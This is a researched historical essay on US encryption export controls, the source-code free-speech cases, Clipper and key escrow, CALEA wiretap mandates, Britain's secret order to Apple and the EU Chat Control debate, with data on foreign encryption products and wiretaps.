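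Beginning in 1996, members of Congress also introduced bills to loosen the controls. Later versions were known as SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. None of the bills had enough support to override the veto that Clinton promised, but in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On September 16, before the House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau call this a careful capitulation, because by changing regulations instead of accepting a new law, the administration kept the power to change them again.

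The administration was also losing its allies' support for the controls. CoCom had dissolved in 1994, and its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 members, including former Soviet-bloc countries. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the members to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were 64 bits or shorter. But Wassenaar let each government decide how to apply the control list, and the members' policies had initially differed widely. Denmark had no controls, while France restricted encryption even at home.

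In April 1999, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network run mainly by the United States and Britain, which intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. The American government denied passing secrets to its own companies, but European governments now had a reason to want their citizens to have strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners. In July the United States followed with similar terms for the same countries, though its own new rules were only six months old.

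The rules published on January 14, 2000, largely abandoned key length as the test. Companies could export retail products, meaning those they sold widely and did not customise for each user, after a single government review that was supposed to take no more than 30 days. People who posted free source code online only had to notify the government. Stricter restrictions remained on sales of many other products to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks. These restrictions were better targeted than the 40-bit limit because the NSA's main target was national communications networks, not ordinary shoppers.

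### Three lawsuits over source code

While officials and companies argued about key length, three programmers went to court over whether the government could require a licence to export source code at all. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing. An export licence looked a lot like prior restraint if source code counted as speech, but not if it counted as a machine in written form, which the government could regulate like other machines.

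In 1994 Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code. Officials said he did not, but when he asked about a diskette containing the same source code, they classified it as a munition. In its final letter to Karn, the U.S. State Department (1995) explained that it controlled the software because the software could encrypt communications, not because of any information in it. By then the book had sold more than 1,500 copies overseas.

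Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was restricting it for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves an important interest and limits speech no more than it has to. Karn argued that the rule served no interest, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this because he thought that whether spreading encryption was dangerous was a foreign-policy question for the president.

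Richey also saw nothing irrational in treating the diskette differently from the book. Karn had conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk. The rule therefore delayed anyone working from the book, but Richey did not ask whether the delay would matter to a foreign intelligence service.

Karn appealed, but in 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding the free-speech question, because the Commerce Department had since taken over export controls on encryption. Karn had to apply again under the new rules, and Commerce refused him too.

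The government controlled the export of encryption but not of hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint and which programmers use to check that nobody has altered a file. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a method of encryption and whose source code took up less than four printed pages. Part of his point was that it made no sense to restrict encryption when people could easily build it from a tool they were free to export. The State Department told him in effect that Snuffle was a munition, and that he needed a licence to publish his code, instructions and academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995.

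Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she struck down the munitions licensing of encryption software as a prior restraint. Bernstein had to amend his complaint after the transfer to Commerce, and in August 1997 Patel reached the same result for the new rules. She suspended her order while the government appealed.

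In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code also makes a computer do something, but Fletcher did not think that was enough to remove its protection as speech. She gave the example of computers that would soon respond to spoken commands, much as language models now respond to ordinary requests. The government, she reasoned, could not require a licence for speech merely because a machine would act on it.

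The ruling was narrow. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result. The majority found that a scheme with these defects could not apply to scientific expression. They did not decide whether a better-designed scheme would be lawful, or whether object code, the form of a program that a computer can run directly, counts as speech.

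In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it. He thought the rules regulated conduct, the export of a tool, and that Bernstein should have challenged how they applied to him rather than the rules as a whole. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but acknowledged the force of Nelson's point and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to hear the case.

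Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department considered this an export because foreigners could read the site. In 1997 it told him that four of his five programs needed licences. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled code.

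In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger because he considered encryption code mainly functional. Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) soon told the judge in their own case that Gwin had expressly disagreed with Patel. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed Gwin in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It held that a program's function was relevant only to whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate it.

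The Sixth Circuit also said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. A judge applying that standard would have to consider whether a licence rule achieves anything when foreigners can get the code elsewhere, which is the question Richey avoided. The court did not answer it, and since the Commerce Department had changed its rules after the oral arguments, the judges sent the case back for Gwin to consider the new ones.

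By then, the Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. It did so in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), an order issued on September 30, 1999, two weeks after Gore's announcement. The rehearing never took place, because the new rules gave the government grounds to argue that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein challenged the revised rules as well, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat.

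So the courts never settled whether the government can require a licence to publish source code. The Sixth Circuit's opinion is the only appeals ruling from the three cases that still stands, and it decided that code is protected without deciding how much. Popular accounts often give *Bernstein* more legal weight than it has. MTSU's encyclopedia entry, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, still calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, although a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The government changed the rules while cases were under way in 1996 and again in 2000, and each time judges had to start again. It may not have done this to avoid losing, since it had plenty of other reasons to change the rules, but Diffie and Landau think it welcomed avoiding a Supreme Court defeat.

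### Whether the policy worked

Diffie and Landau conclude that US export controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The controls have a reputation as a failure because PGP spread abroad despite them, customers rejected the permitted key lengths, and the government gave in.

The two judgments differ partly because they assume different goals. If the goal was to keep strong encryption from foreigners permanently, the policy failed. But intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access to communications in the long run and wanted to delay that loss. The controls probably did delay it. Even in 2000, Diffie and Landau described the share of the world's communications protected by encryption as minuscule, and weak or missing encryption in ordinary products helped the NSA collect messages in bulk.

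The policy most benefited the NSA and the officials who read its reports, because the agency's targets were mainly foreign governments, many of them friendly. It gave less help against a careful criminal, who could install PGP. American software companies lost sales, and their customers at home and abroad got products that were easier to break into. The controls worked less well on people who looked for better encryption than on people who used whatever came with their software. That can be good enough for intelligence gathering, because a government ministry may also rely on ordinary commercial products, but it is a poor result for a restriction aimed at determined misusers.

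Even forty years gives the policy too much credit. For roughly the first twenty-five, few people outside government wanted encryption, so the controls had little to prevent. Diffie and Landau themselves give other reasons why it spread slowly later. It was hard to add to communications systems, and it required a large investment that paid off only if almost everyone else made it too. A fairer estimate is that the policy held back encryption people wanted for a period of perhaps fifteen or twenty years, from the rise of commercial computing to the late 1990s.

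Banks could generally get licences for strong encryption, and by the mid-1980s they relied heavily on products that used DES. Most other users had no such licences and did not use strong encryption. This fits the view that the controls suppressed demand outside banking, but banks also had more to lose from eavesdroppers than almost anyone, so they might have adopted encryption first under any rules.

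In the 1990s, the internet created millions of customers who needed encryption to shop or bank, and it gave them a way to move software across borders. Most potential buyers of American software now lived abroad, so lost exports cost far more than they had in 1950. Open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify, further weakened the controls because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it. The military wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but companies would not build strong security into those products if they could not export them.

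The government's argument also shifted. It had never needed to defend eavesdropping on friendly countries in public, and when it had to, it talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. That argument justified giving the police access to particular messages with a court order, but such access was of little use to an agency that wanted to scan traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau think the intelligence agencies became less enthusiastic about controls as a result.

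These changes happened together, so one history cannot show how much each mattered. The dates do show that no court ordered the government to relax its controls. Gore announced the new policy while the government was challenging the only appeals court ruling against it, and the Sixth Circuit ruled after the new rules had taken effect. The risk of losing may still have encouraged the change. The SAFE bill is a more likely explanation, since the announcement came just before a vote on it, but Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. European decontrol came after the January rules, so it cannot have caused them, but it does explain why the United States loosened them again in July.

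The change does not seem to have depended on Gore's campaign or on the Clinton administration. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

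## The history of key escrow and built-in government access, 1993 to 2026

Export controls kept strong encryption out of most American products. In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export products with strong encryption if the government kept copies of the keys. This arrangement, called key escrow, is the best-known form of exceptional access, which means any design that lets the authorities read otherwise protected data. The 40-bit export limit left every foreign customer with weak encryption, while escrow would give everyone strong encryption and remove its protection only from people named in a court order.

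Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, remembers Vice President Gore saying that the idea "elegantly addresses the issue" when every alternative required an unsatisfying compromise, according to Jarvis and Martin. Companies could decline to take part. The FBI had wanted more. In a classified 1992 report, it argued that police should be able to decrypt messages in real time and that the government should ban encryption that did not allow this.

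### How the Clipper chip worked

The first escrow device was the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. It used Skipjack, a secret NSA method with 80-bit keys, so there were about a trillion times as many possible keys as in the software that companies could then export. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes the design, which he studied as a young researcher at AT&T:

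1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret key. The government split that key into two halves and gave one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new session key, which they used to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its own permanent key. It put this copy and its serial number into a 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field, and encrypted the package with a key that all Clipper chips shared. It then sent the field along with the call.
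4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a valid access field.
5. Police with a court order recorded the call and the access field. They opened the field with the shared key, read the serial number and gave it to the two agencies.
6. Each agency released its half. Police combined the halves into the chip's permanent key, used that to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.

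Each "half" was actually as long as the whole key. If $K$ is the chip's key and $A$ and $B$ are the two agencies' shares, then

$$K = A \oplus B$$

where $\oplus$ means comparing two strings of binary digits and writing 0 wherever they match and 1 wherever they differ. A dishonest official who stole $A$ learned nothing about $K$, because all $2^{80}$ keys were still possible. If the government had simply cut the key in the middle, the thief would have had only $2^{40}$ possibilities left to try, which was within reach of a personal computer.

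Splitting the key protected it only until the agencies released it. Because a chip's key never changed, anyone who had it could decrypt every call from that chip, including calls recorded before the court order or after it expired. Only rules and procedures could limit police to the calls the judge had authorized.

The system used only a 16-bit check to verify that phones sent a valid access field, and Blaze showed in 1994 that this was too weak. He had sent his paper to the NSA, whose staff he describes as extremely good-natured about it. *The New York Times* reported the flaw before he could present it at a conference.

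### Who bought it

AT&T made the only full product that used Clipper. The device, announced in 1992, fitted between a telephone and its handset and originally encrypted calls with DES, the 56-bit government standard. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up the escrow system, the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, and AT&T recalled the DES models. The Clipper version cost more than $1,000 and encrypted calls only if the person at the other end had a compatible device. As an incentive, the government agreed to buy a significant quantity, and it became the main customer.

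Some of Clipper's problems had little to do with surveillance. It required a special chip at a time when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software. The NSA also kept its encryption algorithm, Skipjack, secret until 1998, so outside researchers could not examine it. But critics also asked why a criminal would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read.

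Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had never expected to stop everyone. It assumed that criminals and hobbyists would write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit. He says the agency would have been satisfied if no company with more than $10 million in annual revenue ever wrote an encryption program. Like the export controls, escrow would therefore have been less useful to police pursuing a suspect willing to make some effort to avoid it.

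### Key recovery, 1996 to 1998

In July 1996 the administration announced that trusted private companies, not federal agencies, would hold the keys. It also began calling the scheme "key recovery" and stressing that customers could use it to get back their own data. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it as something everyone would want, since people lose their keys.

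This was a good argument for stored files, because a company may need to open the files of an employee who has died or quit. The police wanted access to phone calls as well, but callers don't need to recover the key to a finished call because they can call again.

In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years, after a single government review, if they promised to build and sell products with key recovery. Licences lasted six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. After the two years, companies would need to include key recovery in any exported product with keys longer than 40 bits.

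Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and it grew to more than fifty members. An official in Gore's office said the government had a critical mass. But companies that joined got better export terms immediately in return for a product they might build later, so the membership figures are poor evidence of how much companies liked the idea. In September 1997 Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had wanted to help and others had not wanted to refuse.

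The plan also depended on other countries, because American companies could not easily sell products abroad if foreign governments and customers thought the US government could read their messages. France supported the United States in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. Britain also supported escrow at first, but the Labour government elected in 1997 was less willing. The OECD declined to endorse escrow that May. In October the European Commission rejected it, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

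By late 1997, McConnell says, people in government generally felt that it was too late and there was little point in holding back American industry. The formal condition lasted until September 1998.

### Why escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin interviewed people who had been involved in the policy to find out why it failed. They asked 55 people for interviews between October 2020 and March 2021. About 30% replied and just over 20% agreed to take part, and the article lists 11 interviewees. They conclude that the decisive factor was industry's fear that escrow would limit its growth abroad.

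| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry feared losing foreign sales | McConnell called industry the biggest factor, and Denning, an FBI adviser, said it may have played the largest role | Nobody tested how many foreign customers would refuse |
| Public knowledge of encryption grew, and experts found flaws | Technical criticism made it harder for officials to say "trust us" | PGP was too hard for most people to use, and escrow outlived Blaze's discovery by three years |
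| Courts might strike down the encryption rules | Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the main driver | McConnell said that briefings to senior officials never treated the cases as relevant |
| Congress opposed the policy | A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued that Congress would have ended it anyway | No bill on either side became law, and the interviewees put little weight on Congress |

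Eleven people are too few to settle the question, especially when recalling events more than twenty years old. Two had represented industry and had a reason to think their lobbying worked. None was an FBI director or a Microsoft executive, although the FBI pushed hardest for escrow and Microsoft led the lobbying against it. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may still be bound by secrecy and that people on all sides may want to protect their reputations.

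Still, their conclusion is plausible because it does not depend only on the lobbyists' accounts. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, had no obvious reason to exaggerate industry's influence over him. He called its resistance an important factor, though not the only one, and said everyone understood that escrow could not work unless companies wanted to make it work.

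The four explanations also overlap. Foreign customers had reason to distrust escrow partly because cryptographers said it was insecure, so the security argument may have mattered most after companies turned it into an argument about sales. The timing of Blaze's paper shows that it did not end the policy in 1994, but it may well have hurt the chip. Industry won the argument, but that does not prove it was right. Baker thinks escrow might have been commercially acceptable if, for example, products sold in Turkey had kept their keys in Turkey, subject to Turkish court orders. He says nobody looked closely at industry's claims or relied on the NSA to assess the market.

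### The security argument against exceptional access

In May 1997 eleven prominent cryptographers and computer scientists published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. Largely the same group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after the heads of the FBI and the British government again called for access to encrypted messages. The group argued that a system that lets the police in also makes it easier for others to get in, and that better engineering can reduce this risk but not remove it.

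Exceptional access conflicts with forward secrecy, a property of modern messaging programs that limits the damage from a stolen key. These programs create temporary keys and delete them after use. A thief who steals a phone's long-term key still can't read messages recorded last year, because the keys to them no longer exist. A government that wants to read those messages needs someone to keep the temporary keys, or some other way to recover them.

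Built-in government access also makes software more complicated. Encryption programs often contain serious mistakes even when their designers are trying to keep everyone out. Designers would have to let in thousands of police forces quickly, without alerting the user, and still recognise forged requests. The 1997 group wrote that building such a system was far beyond the field's experience and competence.

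Finally, a store of keys is an unusually attractive target. If each store has a probability $p$ of being broken into in a given year, and break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ stores fails within $T$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^{nT}$$

Suppose that $p$, the chance that a store of keys fails in a given year, is 1%. One store then has about a 10% chance of failing within ten years. An American company that gives keys to the US government will find it hard to refuse the British or Chinese governments. If twenty countries each demand their own store, the chance that at least one fails within ten years is 87%.

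Splitting each key between two agencies, as Clipper did, reduces this risk. If each agency has a 10% chance of losing its half in a decade, the chance that both do is 1%, assuming the losses are independent. But splitting does not help against someone who deceives both agencies with the same forged court order.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who became Clipper's best-known academic defender, had helped review Skipjack for the government and found no shortcut for breaking it. She argued that splitting the keys and requiring court orders made abuse unlikely. She also thought many criminals would use whatever encryption was convenient, since they already talked on phones they knew the police could tap. Years later, however, she told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI had not had much trouble with encryption when it began to push for escrow.

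Law enforcement agencies ask why a judge who can authorise a search of someone's house should be unable to authorise a search of that person's messages. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, defended exceptional access. They argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew a scheme existed, according to the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. British officials also proposed that messaging companies silently add a government participant to a suspect's chat. This would avoid a central store of keys, but users could no longer trust the app to tell them who was in the conversation.

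Jarvis and Martin consider many of the technical objections purist. They say policymakers needed to know whether the weakness was worth accepting, rather than whether escrow would create one. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the existence of a risk settles the argument. Still, escrow is less well targeted than it looks. The cryptographers established that the risk falls on every user, most of whom would never be named in a court order, and that it grows with the number of users and governments.

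The government still had access after losing the public argument. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described BULLRUN, a programme under which the NSA influenced encryption standards and inserted weaknesses into commercial products. According to *The New York Times*, the agency had engineered a flaw in a standard method of generating random numbers, which encryption needs to produce unpredictable keys. RSA used that method by default in one of its products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the defeat of escrow may have led the agency to invest more in covert access, although the programme's start date is unknown.

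A later case showed that someone else can take over a secret weakness. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that intruders had altered the code in some of its firewalls. Researchers found that the firewalls used the suspect random number method, and that the intruders had changed a value in it so they could decrypt customers' traffic.

### The wiretap law that took hold

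In 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires American phone carriers to design their systems to allow court-ordered wiretaps. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt existing equipment. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

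CALEA succeeded where escrow failed because it was compulsory, the government shared the cost, and carriers already ran the exchanges that calls passed through. Carriers served customers in the United States, so they did not have to persuade foreign buyers to accept American wiretaps. Congress also avoided the hardest question by requiring a carrier to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it.

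A commercial AI model that runs on its developer's servers is more like a phone network than like PGP. The developer can usually read users' requests already, so the authorities can ask it for a suspect's records without a new key escrow system. But any records the developer keeps would also be valuable to hackers.

Intruders have since used or reached wiretap systems in at least two well-known cases. In one, during 2004 and 2005, someone tapped more than 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by secretly activating wiretap functions in Vodafone's exchanges. Vodafone had not bought these functions, but the manufacturer's software included them.

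The American case was larger. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers and might have reached the carriers' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had copied many customers' call records and some information subject to law enforcement requests. In December the cybersecurity agency advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys.

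These cases support the cryptographers' prediction, but the hackers in the American case got into the carriers through much broader weaknesses and would have found plenty to steal without CALEA. The wiretap systems added information that a foreign intelligence service would particularly want, such as clues about whom the FBI was watching. The cases don't show that CALEA was a mistake, since that depends on how much the wiretaps helped investigators.

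### The British order to Apple

Britain has gone further than the United States in demanding access to encrypted data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In January 2025 the government issued one to Apple. The government sought access to the encrypted cloud backups of British and American users, according to *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

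The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to most data in iCloud and can decrypt it when it receives a lawful order. If a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, the keys to backups, photos, notes and some other data stay on the user's devices, so Apple can no longer read that data. Apple still holds the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

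In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. The journalist Martin thinks this was effectively how Apple complied. As with AT&T's recall of its DES phones, the government asked for access to a strong product and the company took it off the market. All British iCloud users lost the option, whether or not the police had any interest in them. A careful criminal could still encrypt files before uploading them, or store them somewhere else.

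American officials objected because the notice covered Americans too. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The British government then issued a second notice that reportedly covered only British users. The tribunal that heard Apple's case cites a *Financial Times* report that dates the second notice to September 2025, while Reuters dates it to July. Reuters may have the month wrong, since Apple challenged the notice in July 2026.

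Apple first brought a claim against the government in early 2025 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that has brought its own claim with Privacy International, says the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim that October. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the current case, attribute the dismissal to a change of circumstances, so the tribunal did not decide whether such notices are lawful. Apple filed its second claim in July 2026.

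For almost two years the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed, telling the tribunal that confirmation would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the judges rejected that argument and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about it. The judges also observed that anyone could find out whether the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot. The contents of the notice remain secret.

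On the substance, the government argues that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." It also says that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide matters that affect public safety. Apple says it has never built a back door into any product and never will. Its lawyers dispute whether the Act covers interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The judges said they could hear both of these legal questions entirely in public.

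As of late November 2026, the government had not publicly withdrawn the notice, and no court had ruled on its legality. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in Britain could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, although people elsewhere could. Britons who already use it will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline. If Apple loses on the question of regulating security features, the government could use the same power against other companies that leave the encryption keys with their users.

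### Message scanning in the European Union

The European Union has been debating a form of access that does not require keys. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, to combat child sexual abuse. It would have allowed authorities to order messaging services to search for abusive material, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. A service can do this through client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks an image before encrypting it or after decrypting it. To find known images, the software compares a short fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints of material that investigators have already identified.

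Supporters point out that this leaves the encryption intact. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says that matching known images works and protects privacy. In 2021, the year before the Commission's proposal, a group of cryptographers and security researchers concluded that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. These views can both be right, because the matching reveals little about a user with no listed images, but whoever controls the list decides what every phone scans for, and users can't easily check the list's contents.

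New images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, are harder to detect because there is no fingerprint to match. The software has to judge the content, so it will make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent messages, scanning a billion of them would produce a million false reports. The rarity of the crime causes the same problem that filters on AI models face.

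The proposal has narrowed since 2022. In November 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a position without an explicit duty to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who argued that the new version would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the regulation. The final text could still change this.

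A temporary regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 allows companies to voluntarily scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. It expires on 3 April 2028, and the remaining dispute is about what should replace it. According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November, summarised in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), at least nine member states want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming or allow only searches for known images. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, and to require prior approval.

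Neither side had moved far by the autumn. After talks on 29 September, the Council's presidency reported that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's approach to search orders for private messages (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*). According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Ireland, which holds the presidency, then appeared to consider bypassing Parliament's negotiating team, although it denied having approached the leaders of Parliament's political groups. On 1 December, Breyer, a campaigner against the regulation, publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

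The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. That afternoon, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still unresolved. Negotiators hoped the next round of talks, set for 8 December, would be the last.

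## Measurements of foreign supply, wiretaps and leftover weak encryption

Opponents of export controls and key escrow predicted that anyone who wanted strong encryption would get it from another country. Law enforcement agencies predicted that encryption would ruin their wiretaps. Counts of foreign encryption products and American wiretaps partly test these predictions. Scans of the internet in 2015 and 2016 also showed that weak encryption left over from the export rules was still a security risk 15 years after the rules ended.

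### What foreign suppliers offered

In June 1999, seven months before the United States dropped most of its limits, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The total had grown by 149 since December 1997. The researchers found the products by appealing for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web.

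At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used a method stronger than 56-bit DES. The smaller number matters more because American companies could by then export 56-bit products themselves, so a foreign customer would not get a longer key by buying DES from a German supplier.

Even the 167 products may not all have been good. Members of Hoffman's team had bought or downloaded some foreign products over the years, and the team judged them about as good on average as American ones. But in a 1996 study that Hoffman and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department and the NSA warned that some products might be less secure than their labels claimed, and that customers had no way to check. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the export controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and the NSA wanted to keep the controls.

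A count also doesn't measure how many people use each product. The 1996 study found that American software still dominated world markets, so hundreds of foreign products could have had few customers in total.

Sales figures are better evidence of substitution, and Hoffman and colleagues give a few. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee that advised the Commerce Department said Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so its American rivals lost much more than encryption sales. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold software that gave the 40-bit export versions of American browsers 128-bit protection, so customers could get around the restriction without switching browsers.

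*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when governments were again asking for access to encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 304 came from the United States, 546 came from other countries, and 15 were of unknown origin. The largest foreign suppliers were Germany (112), Britain (54), Canada (47), France (41) and Sweden (33). Of the foreign products, 44% were free.

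The drop from 805 foreign products in 1999 to 546 in 2016 does not mean that encryption became scarcer. Neither survey was presented as complete, and few products appeared in both. Most of the 1999 products were available only by mail, while by 2016 almost anyone could download almost any product, so users needed fewer local suppliers.

The second survey has weaker evidence on quality than the first, because the researchers relied on marketing material. They saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, but noted that small companies everywhere tended to use encryption methods they had invented themselves, which outside experts have usually not examined. The list also mixes finished messaging apps with password managers and components for programmers. Algeria's only entry, for example, is a free tool for software developers.

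Schneier and colleagues conclude that switching is easy and that a mandatory back door would therefore fail against smart criminals. Their survey shows that criminals had alternatives, including 104 foreign products for messages and 35 for voice calls, but it does not measure how many people would switch. Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that American products are the most widely used, and expect a back door to affect mainly people who do not care enough about surveillance to switch.

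Friendly governments could also have restricted some of the alternatives. The five leading foreign countries made 287 of the 546 foreign products. If all five had agreed to the same restriction as the United States, as CoCom's members once did, it would have covered just over half of the foreign supply. The other 259 products would still have been available, and Germany, one of the five, had publicly rejected back doors.

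A software company can also move to another country, and other programmers can continue a program after its developers stop. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it that year, but programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued separate versions.

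### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

American courts publish an annual count of the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. In 2015 there were 13, and police failed to read the messages in 11 of them. Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) reported that state police encountered encryption 22 times in 2014 and seven times in 2015. The FBI was warning at the time that its investigations were "going dark", and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) argued from these figures that the warnings were exaggerated.

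The figures look very different now. The latest edition, U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, and the courts' earlier figures give these totals:

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | State wiretaps that met encryption | Federal wiretaps that met encryption | Share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 7 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 238 | 234 | 22% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 258 | 350 | 26% |
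| 2025 | 1,735 | 229 | 296 | 30% |

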